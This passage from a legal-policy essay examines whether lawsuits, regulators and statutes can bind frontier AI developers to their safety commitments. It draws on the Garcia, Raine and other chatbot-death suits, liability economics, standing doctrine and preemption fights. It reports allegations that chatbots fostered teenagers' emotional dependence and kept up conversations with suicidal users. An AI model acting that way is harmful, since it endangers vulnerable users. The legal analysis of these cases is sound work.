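Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had supplied computing power and later agreed to license the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. A judge at that stage assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling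 did not decide whether they were.

The companies argued that they owed Sewell no duty, since the law rarely holds one person responsible for the suicide of another who is not in their custody or control. Conway found a duty on a different basis in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). Under Florida law, anyone who creates a general, foreseeable risk to others and can control it must take precautions. Garcia had alleged in detail that the defendants knew the risks when they released the app.

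Some of that detail came from Google's safety work. The founders had built an earlier chatbot model at Google, where employees warned that users might read too much meaning into its words. Google refused to release the model in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the founders left to start their own company. Conway held that Google's internal research could support a finding that it actually knew Character.AI was defective. She did not ask whether anyone had complied with Google's policies.

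A safety framework could prove knowledge in the same way, because a developer that has published a description of a danger cannot easily claim that the danger was unforeseeable. This gives companies a reason not to look for dangers. But a framework about weapons and cyberattacks is poor evidence that the developer foresaw a teenager's emotional dependence on a chatbot.

A promise can also create a duty where none existed. Under a rule many states follow, someone who undertakes to protect others and does it carelessly may be liable if this increases the danger or if people relied on the protection. A developer that offered to alert parents when a child was in danger, then let the alerts fail, might be liable under this rule. A general promise to manage catastrophic risk is much less likely to qualify, since few people would give up their own precautions because of it.

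Garcia's strict liability claims required the app to be a product. Conway also treated it as one, but only for claims about its design. Garcia could sue because the app did not check users' ages and its characters imitated human mannerisms, but not because of the ideas the characters expressed. A commitment to check ages therefore fits this ruling better than a commitment about what a model will say.

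The defendants mainly argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. Conway was "not prepared" to decide that so early. In its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free speech group FIRE called her analysis cursory and noted that the defendants had no automatic right to an immediate appeal. If a higher court eventually protects such output, some claims will fail even if the developer clearly broke its promises.

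No higher court will decide the point in this case, because the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also agreed to settle similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms that the court documents did not disclose (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026). At the time, social media companies facing comparable claims were weeks from trial (Miller, *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, 2026).

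Other judges don't have to follow the ruling, and Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like Garcia's may give claimants "false hope". Still, litigation may have influenced Character.AI before it settled. In November 2025 the company stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots, though regulators and legislators were also putting pressure on it.

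### Raine and the shortened safety tests

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) lists seven claims, including negligence and strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. The parents say OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025).

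They also allege that OpenAI moved up the release of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to beat a Google announcement by a day, and that it squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week in May 2024 to do so. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune that the case would test whether OpenAI had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". When the press first reported the shortened schedule in 2024, OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners.

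This allegation comes close to asking a jury to enforce a developer's safety plan, but OpenAI's plan at the time, the Preparedness Framework, covered other dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and a model's ability to act autonomously. Tests for those risks would probably not have revealed how ChatGPT would respond to a suicidal teenager over several months. Even if OpenAI rushed those tests, it could argue that rushing them made no difference to Adam. The parents need evidence that OpenAI also shortened or skipped tests of how the model handled self-harm.

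Their amended complaint of October 2025 relies on more relevant documents, OpenAI's published instructions for conversations about suicide, which it alleges the company loosened twice in the year before Adam's death. A jury could compare the versions and ask why the company dropped a precaution it had once thought necessary. OpenAI could answer that it was trying to take more care, because a flat refusal to talk may make a distressed person feel worse.

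OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

In February 2026 a California court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI so that one judge could manage them (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) listed Raine's case among them and paused the cases until a trial judge took over. Families were still fighting OpenAI in San Francisco on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the suit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.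 That suit is one of three negligence suits that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October. Bernard and Hendrix counted five new private complaints that week, not all about injuries (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026)).

A related federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. His estate accuses OpenAI of knowingly bypassing safety parameters before releasing GPT-4o, according to the estate's law firm, Hagens Berman. In April 2026 a judge refused to make the estate wait for a parallel state case about the mother's death (Daily Journal, 2026). The order addressed which court should hear the dispute and did not consider OpenAI's safety commitments.

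### When skipping a test is careless

If one of these cases reaches a jury, it will have to decide how much testing a careful developer would have done. Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat radio case, proposed a formula in 1947 after a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank. If a precaution costs *B*, the probability of harm is *P* and the size of the harm is *L*, a company is negligent if it omits the precaution when

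*B* < *P* × *L*.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so *P* should be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to test how a new chatbot behaves in very long conversations. The test costs $2 million and delays the release by a week, which costs another $3 million in lost profit, so *B* is $5 million. There is a 4% chance that the chatbot has a fault that would cause $500 million of harm by injuring users. The test would lead the company to find and fix such a fault half the time, so it reduces the probability of harm by 2 percentage points. Its expected benefit is 0.02 × $500 million, or $10 million. Because this is more than *B*, skipping the test is negligent.

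If the test delayed the release by four weeks, *B* would rise to $14 million and skipping it would be reasonable under the formula.

A developer's safety framework can be evidence of how much a precaution would have cost and how serious the danger was. If the developer promised to run a safety test but did not, the claimant can argue that the developer's own experts thought the test affordable and the danger serious. The developer can reply that it deliberately promised more than the law required. If it did run the test, its framework and records help show that it took care, especially if its competitors did less. As with industry standards, neither keeping nor breaking the commitment is conclusive.

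The formula is much harder to apply to a catastrophe. Suppose the same $5 million test would halve the risk of an accident costing $1 trillion. Skipping the test is negligent only if the original risk was above 1 in 100,000, the level at which halving it reduces the expected loss by $5 million. Experts disagree about such risks by far more than a factor of ten, so a jury would have little basis for deciding whether the risk was above that threshold. This is a good argument for Ball's plan, under which private regulators would check in advance that developers had met "a heightened standard of care".

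Strict product liability depends less on whether the company was careful, but a framework can still matter. Under one of California's tests for a defective design, the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. In a 2018 case about a Toyota pickup truck without electronic stability control, the California Supreme Court held that evidence of industry practice can sometimes be relevant to that comparison. A claimant might similarly use a developer's framework, or a competitor's, to show that a safer design was feasible.

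### Whether keeping the promise would have prevented the injury

To win compensation, a claimant must usually prove both that the company was negligent and that taking care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. In the chatbot example, the developer was negligent to skip a test that would have led to a repair half the time. The claimant must show a probability above 50%, so an injured user with no better evidence would lose.

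The claimant has to show that the test would have found the fault, that the developer would have acted on the result, and that its action would have prevented the injury. If each of these is 80% likely given the one before, the probability of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, just over the 50% threshold. If the developer's framework required it to hold back any model that failed, the claimant can argue that the developer would almost certainly have acted on the result, which raises the probability to about 64%. Conditional commitments like this therefore help prove causation as well as breach.

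Kierans and colleagues use health care to show how difficult it can be to prove what caused an injury. When an AI system supervised by a doctor contributes to a medical error, courts can struggle to separate the doctor's mistake from the software's malfunction. Kierans and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for general-purpose models. Aviation offers a partial solution. Its software standard, DO-178C, calls for developers to keep records that trace each safety requirement through to testing. Similar records for AI could show a jury what a missing test would have examined, or help an innocent developer show that its model was not the cause.

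In the same paper, Kierans and colleagues argue that many developers may already be in breach of their duty of care. In a 2024 supplement to its voluntary risk framework, NIST suggested having a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. The White House commitments of 2023 named the NIST framework as an example of shared standards, yet many companies appeared to have no such plan. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a company without one would be liable for any damage that resulted from not having it. This conclusion is too strong, because NIST only suggested the plan and a jury could find that a developer had managed the risk some other way. The claimant would also have to show that a plan would have stopped the particular system that caused the injury.

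European claimants will soon find it easier to prove their cases. The European Commission abandoned a proposed AI liability directive in 2025, but EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply a new Product Liability Directive that expressly covers software. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence under a court order, the court must presume that its product was defective, though the company can rebut this. Courts can also presume causation in some technically complex cases.

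### Foreseeing other people's crimes

The chain of causation is longer when a user attacks someone else. On 10 February 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families filed seven suits in April, claiming that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but had not told the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). Students, teachers and others who were present filed thirty more complaints in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

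OpenAI has said the account did not meet its threshold for contacting the police. The claimants can argue that OpenAI foresaw the danger because the account was flagged, while OpenAI can argue that it followed a considered policy for deciding which users to report. A jury that accepted OpenAI's argument could still find the threshold too high.

The suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University raises the same issue. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the attack was unforeseeable and that the company had no legal duty to alert anyone. The claimant, whose husband died in the attack, has also responded to a free speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

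Foreseeability limits both the duty of care and the harms for which a negligent company must pay. Courts generally require a company to foresee the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact way it happened. A cyberattack carried out with a model's help could meet that test, but it is less clear what should count as the same kind of harm when a model finds a new way to cause it. Selbst argued in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that people who rely on AI tools often cannot foresee the tools' errors, so victims could be left with nobody to hold negligent.

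One response is to relax the requirement for developers. Kierans and colleagues argue that AI developers should be responsible for misuse, much as nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate. A published framework would make this change less drastic, because it identifies in advance some of the misuse the developer expects. Ball would object that a looser test has no obvious limit. A court could partly answer that objection by extending liability only to dangers that developers had identified themselves, though this would again reward developers that identified fewer.

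Nuclear law offers less support for treating voluntary standards as binding than for imposing responsibility for third parties. After the Three Mile Island accident, a federal appeals court held that federal limits on radiation exposure determined the operators' duty of care. Those limits were binding regulations, and no comparable federal limits exist for frontier AI.

In one case, a judge temporarily made a developer's safety measure compulsory. A California woman said that her former partner had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions. OpenAI had suspended his account, and in April 2026 the judge ordered it to keep the account locked until a further hearing on 6 May (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The order enforced a step OpenAI had already taken rather than a published commitment, but it shows that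 a court can act before further injury when the danger and the remedy are specific.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Even if victims could prove every part of their case, a developer could not pay them more than its assets and insurance, so the threat of liability stops growing once the damages exceed that amount. Economists call a defendant that cannot pay the full damages "judgment-proof". If a developer has $10 billion of assets and insurance combined, and its model has a 1% chance each year of causing a serious accident, the developer can expect to pay at most $100 million a year on average, however much harm the accident would cause.

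| Harm if the accident happens | Expected harm per year | Expected payment per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $100 million |

If an accident causes up to $10 billion in harm, the developer expects to pay for all of it. Its expected payment stays at $100 million for any larger accident.

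Suppose a precaution would cost $200 million a year and halve the risk of an accident that would do $100 billion of harm. If it prevents $500 million of expected harm a year, it is worthwhile. But it saves the developer only $50 million a year in expected liability, so a developer concerned only with money would not take it. The richest technology companies could pay much more in damages than this developer, but a large enough catastrophe would exceed what they could pay too.

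The problem also affects liability caps. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the US nuclear industry must pay for an accident. Kierans and colleagues favour a similar cap for AI developers that earn a safety certificate, because it would encourage them to document their work. They acknowledge that a cap does not reduce the possible harm. If the cap were lower than the company's assets, the incentive in the table would level off even sooner, so the certificate would have to require enough precautions to compensate.

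Weil's proposal has two parts that address different weaknesses in negligence law. The first is strict liability. In the earlier example, a developer could reasonably skip the chatbot test if it caused a four-week delay, and the injured users would bear $20 million of expected harm. Under strict liability the developer would pay for that harm, so it would have a reason to invent a faster test. The claimant would still have to prove that the system caused the injury. Strict liability also normally covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity dangerous, so courts would still need a way to decide which harms count.

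The second part, punitive damages for near misses, deals with harm too large for any company to pay for. In the table, a developer facing a $100 billion accident expects to pay $900 million a year less than the harm it risks. Suppose the same weakness in its models also causes three small accidents a year. A court could restore the missing incentive by adding $300 million to each award. Weil would apply the same principle but estimate the risk separately for each accident.

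The rarer small accidents are, the larger each award must be. If one happens every ten years, each award would have to include an extra $9 billion, nearly everything the developer has. If one happens every twenty years, the extra amount would be $18 billion, which the developer could not pay. California also does not let insurance cover punitive damages, so the practical limit would be even lower. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, which would make more money available for ordinary compensation and give insurers a reason to check safety practices, but insurers have limited funds too.

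The scheme also assumes that measures that prevent small accidents will help prevent a catastrophe. But a developer might fix only the faults that had led to lawsuits, and so avoid further damages awards without making a catastrophe much less likely.

A safety framework could make near-miss damages easier to justify. To award them, a court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen, and the developer's own risk assessments may be the best evidence available. Under existing law, punitive damages usually require conscious disregard for safety, and proof that a company wrote down a danger and then ignored its own safeguards could help a claimant show it. A developer that had honestly tried to follow its framework would have a good defense against that claim.

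Settlements are a serious obstacle to this approach. A company facing a near-miss award would have strong reason to pay the victims generously before a court could estimate the wider risk, and most victims would have good reason to accept. Unlike the FTC's consent orders, private settlements are often confidential. Character.AI and Google's settlement with Garcia may change how they behave, but other developers cannot learn from it what level of care a court would expect.

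## Where courts would fail to bind frontier AI developers

A family that sues over a death can show that it has been harmed, but the most important frontier AI commitments concern disasters that have not happened. Waiting for a disaster before suing is a poor option because the damages could exceed everything the developer owns. Yet a US court may have no power to enforce a commitment in advance. Some obstacles stop almost any lawsuit, while others stop only private plaintiffs and leave public enforcers free to act.

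### Harm that has not happened yet

The federal rule on future injuries comes mainly from a surveillance case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. They often spoke to people abroad whom the government was likely to be watching. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that theirs depended on a chain of guesses. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, use this law rather than another, get a special court's approval, and intercept a conversation with one of the plaintiffs. Some of them had paid to travel abroad for conversations they no longer dared to have by telephone. The Court disregarded those costs, because otherwise anyone could obtain standing by taking precautions.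 It acknowledged in a footnote that a "substantial risk" had sometimes been enough.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) limited what Congress can do about this by holding that a statute cannot turn a breach that has hurt nobody into an injury. The credit agency TransUnion had wrongly marked 8,185 people's files as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A federal statute required reasonable care over accuracy and let consumers sue. The Supreme Court allowed damages for this carelessness only to the 1,853 people whose files TransUnion had sent to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not recover damages for the risk that somebody might one day see the false label. A plaintiff who faces a serious and imminent risk of harm can still ask for an injunction.

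Suppose a developer releases a model without a safeguard that its framework promised, and a woman in Chicago sues to have the model withdrawn. She would have to show that a criminal would use the model for an attack, that the safeguard would have stopped him, that the attack would succeed, and that it would reach her. If each of the first three steps had a 20% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 0.8%, and the chance that the attack would also reach her in Chicago would be lower still. After *TransUnion*, a statute letting every citizen sue over broken safety frameworks would not help her in federal court.

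Large organisations have sometimes established standing by adding up their members' risks. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The extra lifetime risk of skin cancer was about 1 in 200,000 per person, but the group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them could be expected to become ill. That reasoning works when a danger strikes people separately, so it helps least with the largest dangers, catastrophes that would hurt everyone together. If such a catastrophe has a 1% chance of hurting one member, the chance that any member will be hurt is still 1%, however many people join.

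Public enforcers avoid most of these difficulties. The constitutional rule applies only to federal courts, so an attorney general suing in state court under a state consumer law need not show that the state was injured. The FTC can sue in federal court because Congress has authorised it to enforce the law. States suing in federal court over their own injuries have had some advantage since *Massachusetts v. EPA*, although three justices suggested in 2023 that lower courts should stop relying on it.

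Developers can get into court much earlier than the people they might harm. On 29 December 2025, xAI challenged a California law that would take effect three days later. The state argued that the company lacked standing, but the judge disagreed. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI had published only a limited disclosure and did not want to publish more, and that the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. These facts made the threat of a penalty credible enough for xAI to have standing.

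### No regulator to compel

Someone who cannot sue a developer might ask a court to make a regulator act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from executing people with drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce a law, partly because agencies have limited staff and have to choose their cases. Courts can review such a decision if the statute specifies when the agency must act.

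In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a court can compel an agency to take only a discrete action that the law requires. An environmental group complained that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage land that a statute told it to preserve. The Court unanimously refused to order the Bureau to protect the land better, because judges would have ended up supervising its daily work. The Bureau had also written in its plan that it would monitor vehicles in one area, but the Court treated this as a statement of priorities and not a binding commitment. An agency's promises about its own work can therefore be even harder to enforce than a company's.

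No federal AI statute has a mandatory trigger like the one in the Clean Air Act. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general was still urging Congress to create a comprehensive framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). The FTC may sue a developer that breaks a promise, but under *Heckler* nobody can force it to. President Trump's June 2026 executive order established federal reviews of new frontier models, but they are voluntary. A presidential deadline is not much use to a plaintiff either. In December 2025, Trump told the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation of onerous state AI laws by 11 March 2026. The department had still not done so when Jenner & Block published *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, about a case that began in April.

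A petition for a new rule is more promising. *Massachusetts v. EPA* distinguished such petitions from requests to enforce existing law, and courts will review an agency's refusal to make a rule, though leniently. The petitioner still needs an agency with suitable powers and some duty to use them. The FTC can make rules about widespread deceptive practices, but no statute requires it to make one about AI.

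Federal agencies can act quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock (2026) pointed out in *Congress Should Do Something* that, in practice, this meant withdrawing the model from the public. He thought the department's authority was questionable and wanted Congress to grant it proper authority.

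The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill that Bullock analysed, would give a plaintiff part of what they need. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, into a regulator and require it to write rules for licensing private auditors and for the minimum content of audits. If the Center failed to write them, a court could order it to. But the draft only permits the Commerce Department to set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, so a court probably could not order the department to set them.

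### Agencies with less room to interpret the law

An agency that wants to bind AI developers needs a statute that gives it the power to do so. For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find an agency's view persuasive.

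This makes it riskier to stretch an old law to cover AI or to fill a gap in a new one. Under the Great American draft, for example, the Center could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but Bullock found no clear power to penalise a developer that hires an auditor and ignores its findings. The Center might try to create that power by regulation, but he doubted that courts would read the draft so broadly.

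*Loper Bright* does not affect most of the other routes, including state consumer law and negligence. A judge who interprets a general duty directly, as in the Domino's case, does not need an agency's interpretation. Congress can also explicitly give an agency discretion. The decision can even help states, because if the FTC concludes in its final policy statement on AI outputs that federal deception law overrides a state's AI law, a judge will not have to defer to that opinion.

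### Limits on what a state can make a company publish

SB 53 works by making companies publish safety plans, but the First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that compel speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out the tests that courts use:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test for a law that dictates what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
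- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Lawyers call this the *Central Hudson* test.
- **Zauderer review** applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". They must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome, and most pass.

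The outcome often depends on which test the judge chooses. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the owner of X, formerly Twitter, challenged a California law requiring social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement because it made companies address politically contentious subjects using categories the state had chosen. The same court also blocked a California law that required online services to assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful content.

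The children's case is the more worrying precedent for SB 53. A frontier developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, which are judgements that experts disagree about. Some subjects its plan must cover, such as the security of unreleased models, also have little to do with any sale, so a court may be reluctant to call the plan commercial speech.

xAI's suit may show how far the Ninth Circuit will take these precedents. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data on twelve topics, including its sources and whether it contains personal information. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that the law compelled speech, took its property without compensation and was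 too vague.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training disclosure law on 4 March 2026. He thought the summaries it requires were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. He found that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on its free speech claim (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026), but a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of success. The trade secret claim was weaker because xAI had described what AI developers in general might want to hide without alleging that its own datasets were unusual.

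xAI appealed. On 18 November it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal, and the court had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summaries to ingredient labels and asks the court to use *Zauderer*. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also argues for a relaxed test. A broad ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported, although the campaigners it interviewed expected the company to lose. They oppose the suit, so theirs is not a neutral forecast. A narrower ruling that merely confirmed intermediate scrutiny would still give other developers a reason to sue.

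California's best defence of SB 53 comes from *X Corp.* The judges suggested that a state could require a company to disclose its existing policies, and most leading developers had written safety frameworks before any law required one. States could also ask for more information in confidence. One reason Bernal treated AB 2013 strictly was that it makes companies address the public directly, whereas SB 53 has developers send a state office summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

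A victory for xAI would not protect a company that lied to its customers, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements. But if developers could refuse to publish their plans, enforcers would have fewer statements to compare with the developers' conduct. Some companies already publish very little. Bullock described xAI's framework under SB 53 as "barebones" and saw no realistic way for California to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide.

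### Federal attempts to displace state laws

Since most of the binding American law on frontier AI comes from the states, preemption could remove much of it at once. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot itself preempt state law, as Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* emphasised, so the task force needs arguments based on the Constitution or existing statutes. The law firm expected it to make three:

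| Argument against state AI laws | States' likely answer |
|---|---|
| Safety and transparency duties compel speech. | The laws regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally. |
| AI development crosses state lines, so one state's rules burden the whole country's commerce. | Courts weigh burdens against benefits, and often defer to states on consumer protection and safety. |
| Thresholds based on computing power are arbitrary and intrude on national security policy. | No federal statute sets a different threshold. |

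The answer in the last row follows from Manatt's point about the lack of federal legislation, though the firm does not give that answer itself. On interstate commerce, states can also cite a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of those pigs.

The Justice Department has so far supported xAI's lawsuits against states and does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. On 9 April 2026 xAI challenged Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and the department moved to join the case fifteen days later. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, this appeared to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the executive order. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026)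 said Colorado violated constitutional equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. It did not argue preemption. The equal protection argument would not work against SB 53, which does not mention race or sex.

Colorado agreed not to enforce its law against xAI until the court had ruled on a preliminary injunction (Jenner & Block). By July the state had repealed the law (Sequeira (2026), *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Colorado legislators had been reconsidering it before the suit, so the suit was at most one cause of the repeal. In August the Justice Department also filed a statement supporting xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Raw Story (2026), *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*). In November it announced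 a separate group to coordinate the department's own enforcement against the misuse of AI (Dille (2026), *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

Congress could preempt state laws far more effectively. The Great American draft would, for three years, displace any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office expected this to cover AB 2013 and to "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Under the federal version, which state attorneys general could enforce, large developers would still have to publish frameworks, and penalties could reach $1 million a day. A ninety-day breach could cost $90 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if a court counted it as one violation.

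Bullock considered the draft's safety provisions the best anyone had proposed in Congress but opposed it because of the preemption clause. The clause uses the words "specifically regulating", which appear in no earlier statute, and he thought a court would probably read them to cover more than the three frontier laws. But general laws would survive, so the draft would not stop a deception claim like Bonta's or a negligence suit. Developers might still argue, as Honda did over airbags, that a federal rule had deliberately left the choice to them.

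In July, Obernolte and Trahan's proposals on audits and transparency became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It will lapse in early January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes it. Democrats won the House and the Senate in November (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). They are planning many AI bills for the new session (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026), and Trahan does not want her party to wait for the next presidential election (Trahan, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, 2026).

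*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) predicted that Congress would pass a stronger bill within months, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption. On the morning after the vote, Hashim thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats, in which case they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. But *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) noted that Trump can veto any bill. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the House and 67 senators, including eleven Republicans. Hashim thought Trump might sign, partly because AI companies were becoming less opposed to regulation. If such a bill becomes law, legislators will have done more than any court to make safety commitments binding.

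### Models that a court cannot easily reach

A company can use a model internally for months before selling access to it. Deception law and product liability apply poorly to this period because they mainly cover what a company sells. General duties not to endanger other people also cover internal use, so the nuisance claim against OpenAI could matter more than its novelty suggests. SB 53 and the Great American draft also require plans for risks from internal use.

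The harder problem is finding out what happened, because outsiders may not know that an internal model exists. Enforcement therefore depends on employees. Bullock criticised the draft for protecting only those who report a violation of federal law. The draft would not protect an employee who revealed a serious danger that broke no law.

American courts would also have difficulty binding foreign developers. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024. An American court could hear a claim that Zhipu had broken them only if Zhipu had enough contact with the place where the plaintiff sued, usually by doing business there. Even then, courts in other countries rarely enforce American injunctions or civil penalties. SB 53's main duties also do not apply to a foreign developer whose corporate group has less than $500 million in annual revenue.

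Courts and regulators have some influence over foreign companies that want to sell to customers in their territory. The EU's AI Act covers companies outside Europe that offer their models there, so the European Commission can order a foreign model off the market. But a court has little power over a developer with no customers or assets in its territory.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can obey an injunction by switching the model off. If it has published the weights for anyone to download, other people have copies that it cannot recall or repair. They can remove the safeguards, and the developer will then argue that whoever removed them caused the harm. A court could order the developer to stop distributing the weights, and websites that host them might comply too, but a determined criminal would probably still find a copy.

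Commitments about downloadable models have to take effect before release, because a week later only penalties and damages would be of much use. SB 53 helps by requiring a large developer's plan to cover the review of safeguards before it releases a model. An attorney general who learned that a company was about to skip that review could ask for an injunction before the release.

### Whether courts are too slow

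In the older histories, many years passed between the first formal demand or major suit and a binding federal rule. The last column of the table below converts that delay into AI model releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, and its safety report for GPT-5.5 is dated 23 April, eleven weeks later. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 is dated 16 April, and Fable 5 was available by 12 June, about eight weeks later. Both report dates come from a list of sources compiled by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. The table counts one release every eleven weeks, the longer of the two intervals.

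| Subject | Starting point | Binding rule | Time to rule | Time to first main compliance date | Releases before the rule, at one every 11 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government websites | Suit against Target, 2006 | 2024 | 18 years | 21 years | About 85 |
| Vehicle emissions | Petition, October 1999 | 2010 | 10½ years | 12 years | About 50 |
| Emergency braking | Petition, January 2016 | 2024 | 8 years | Nearly 14 years | About 40 |

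The compliance dates for government websites and braking are still in the future, and NHTSA has proposed delaying the braking date by two years. There is no figure for business websites, the subject of the Target suit, because they still have no binding federal standard.

Courts caused only part of these delays. In the emissions case, EPA took almost four years to refuse the petition, the litigation took three and a half, and the agency needed another three to write its standards. The comparison with model releases also somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a rule that requires a developer to test every model before release would still apply to the next one. Even so, a developer could have released dozens of models before such a rule took effect.

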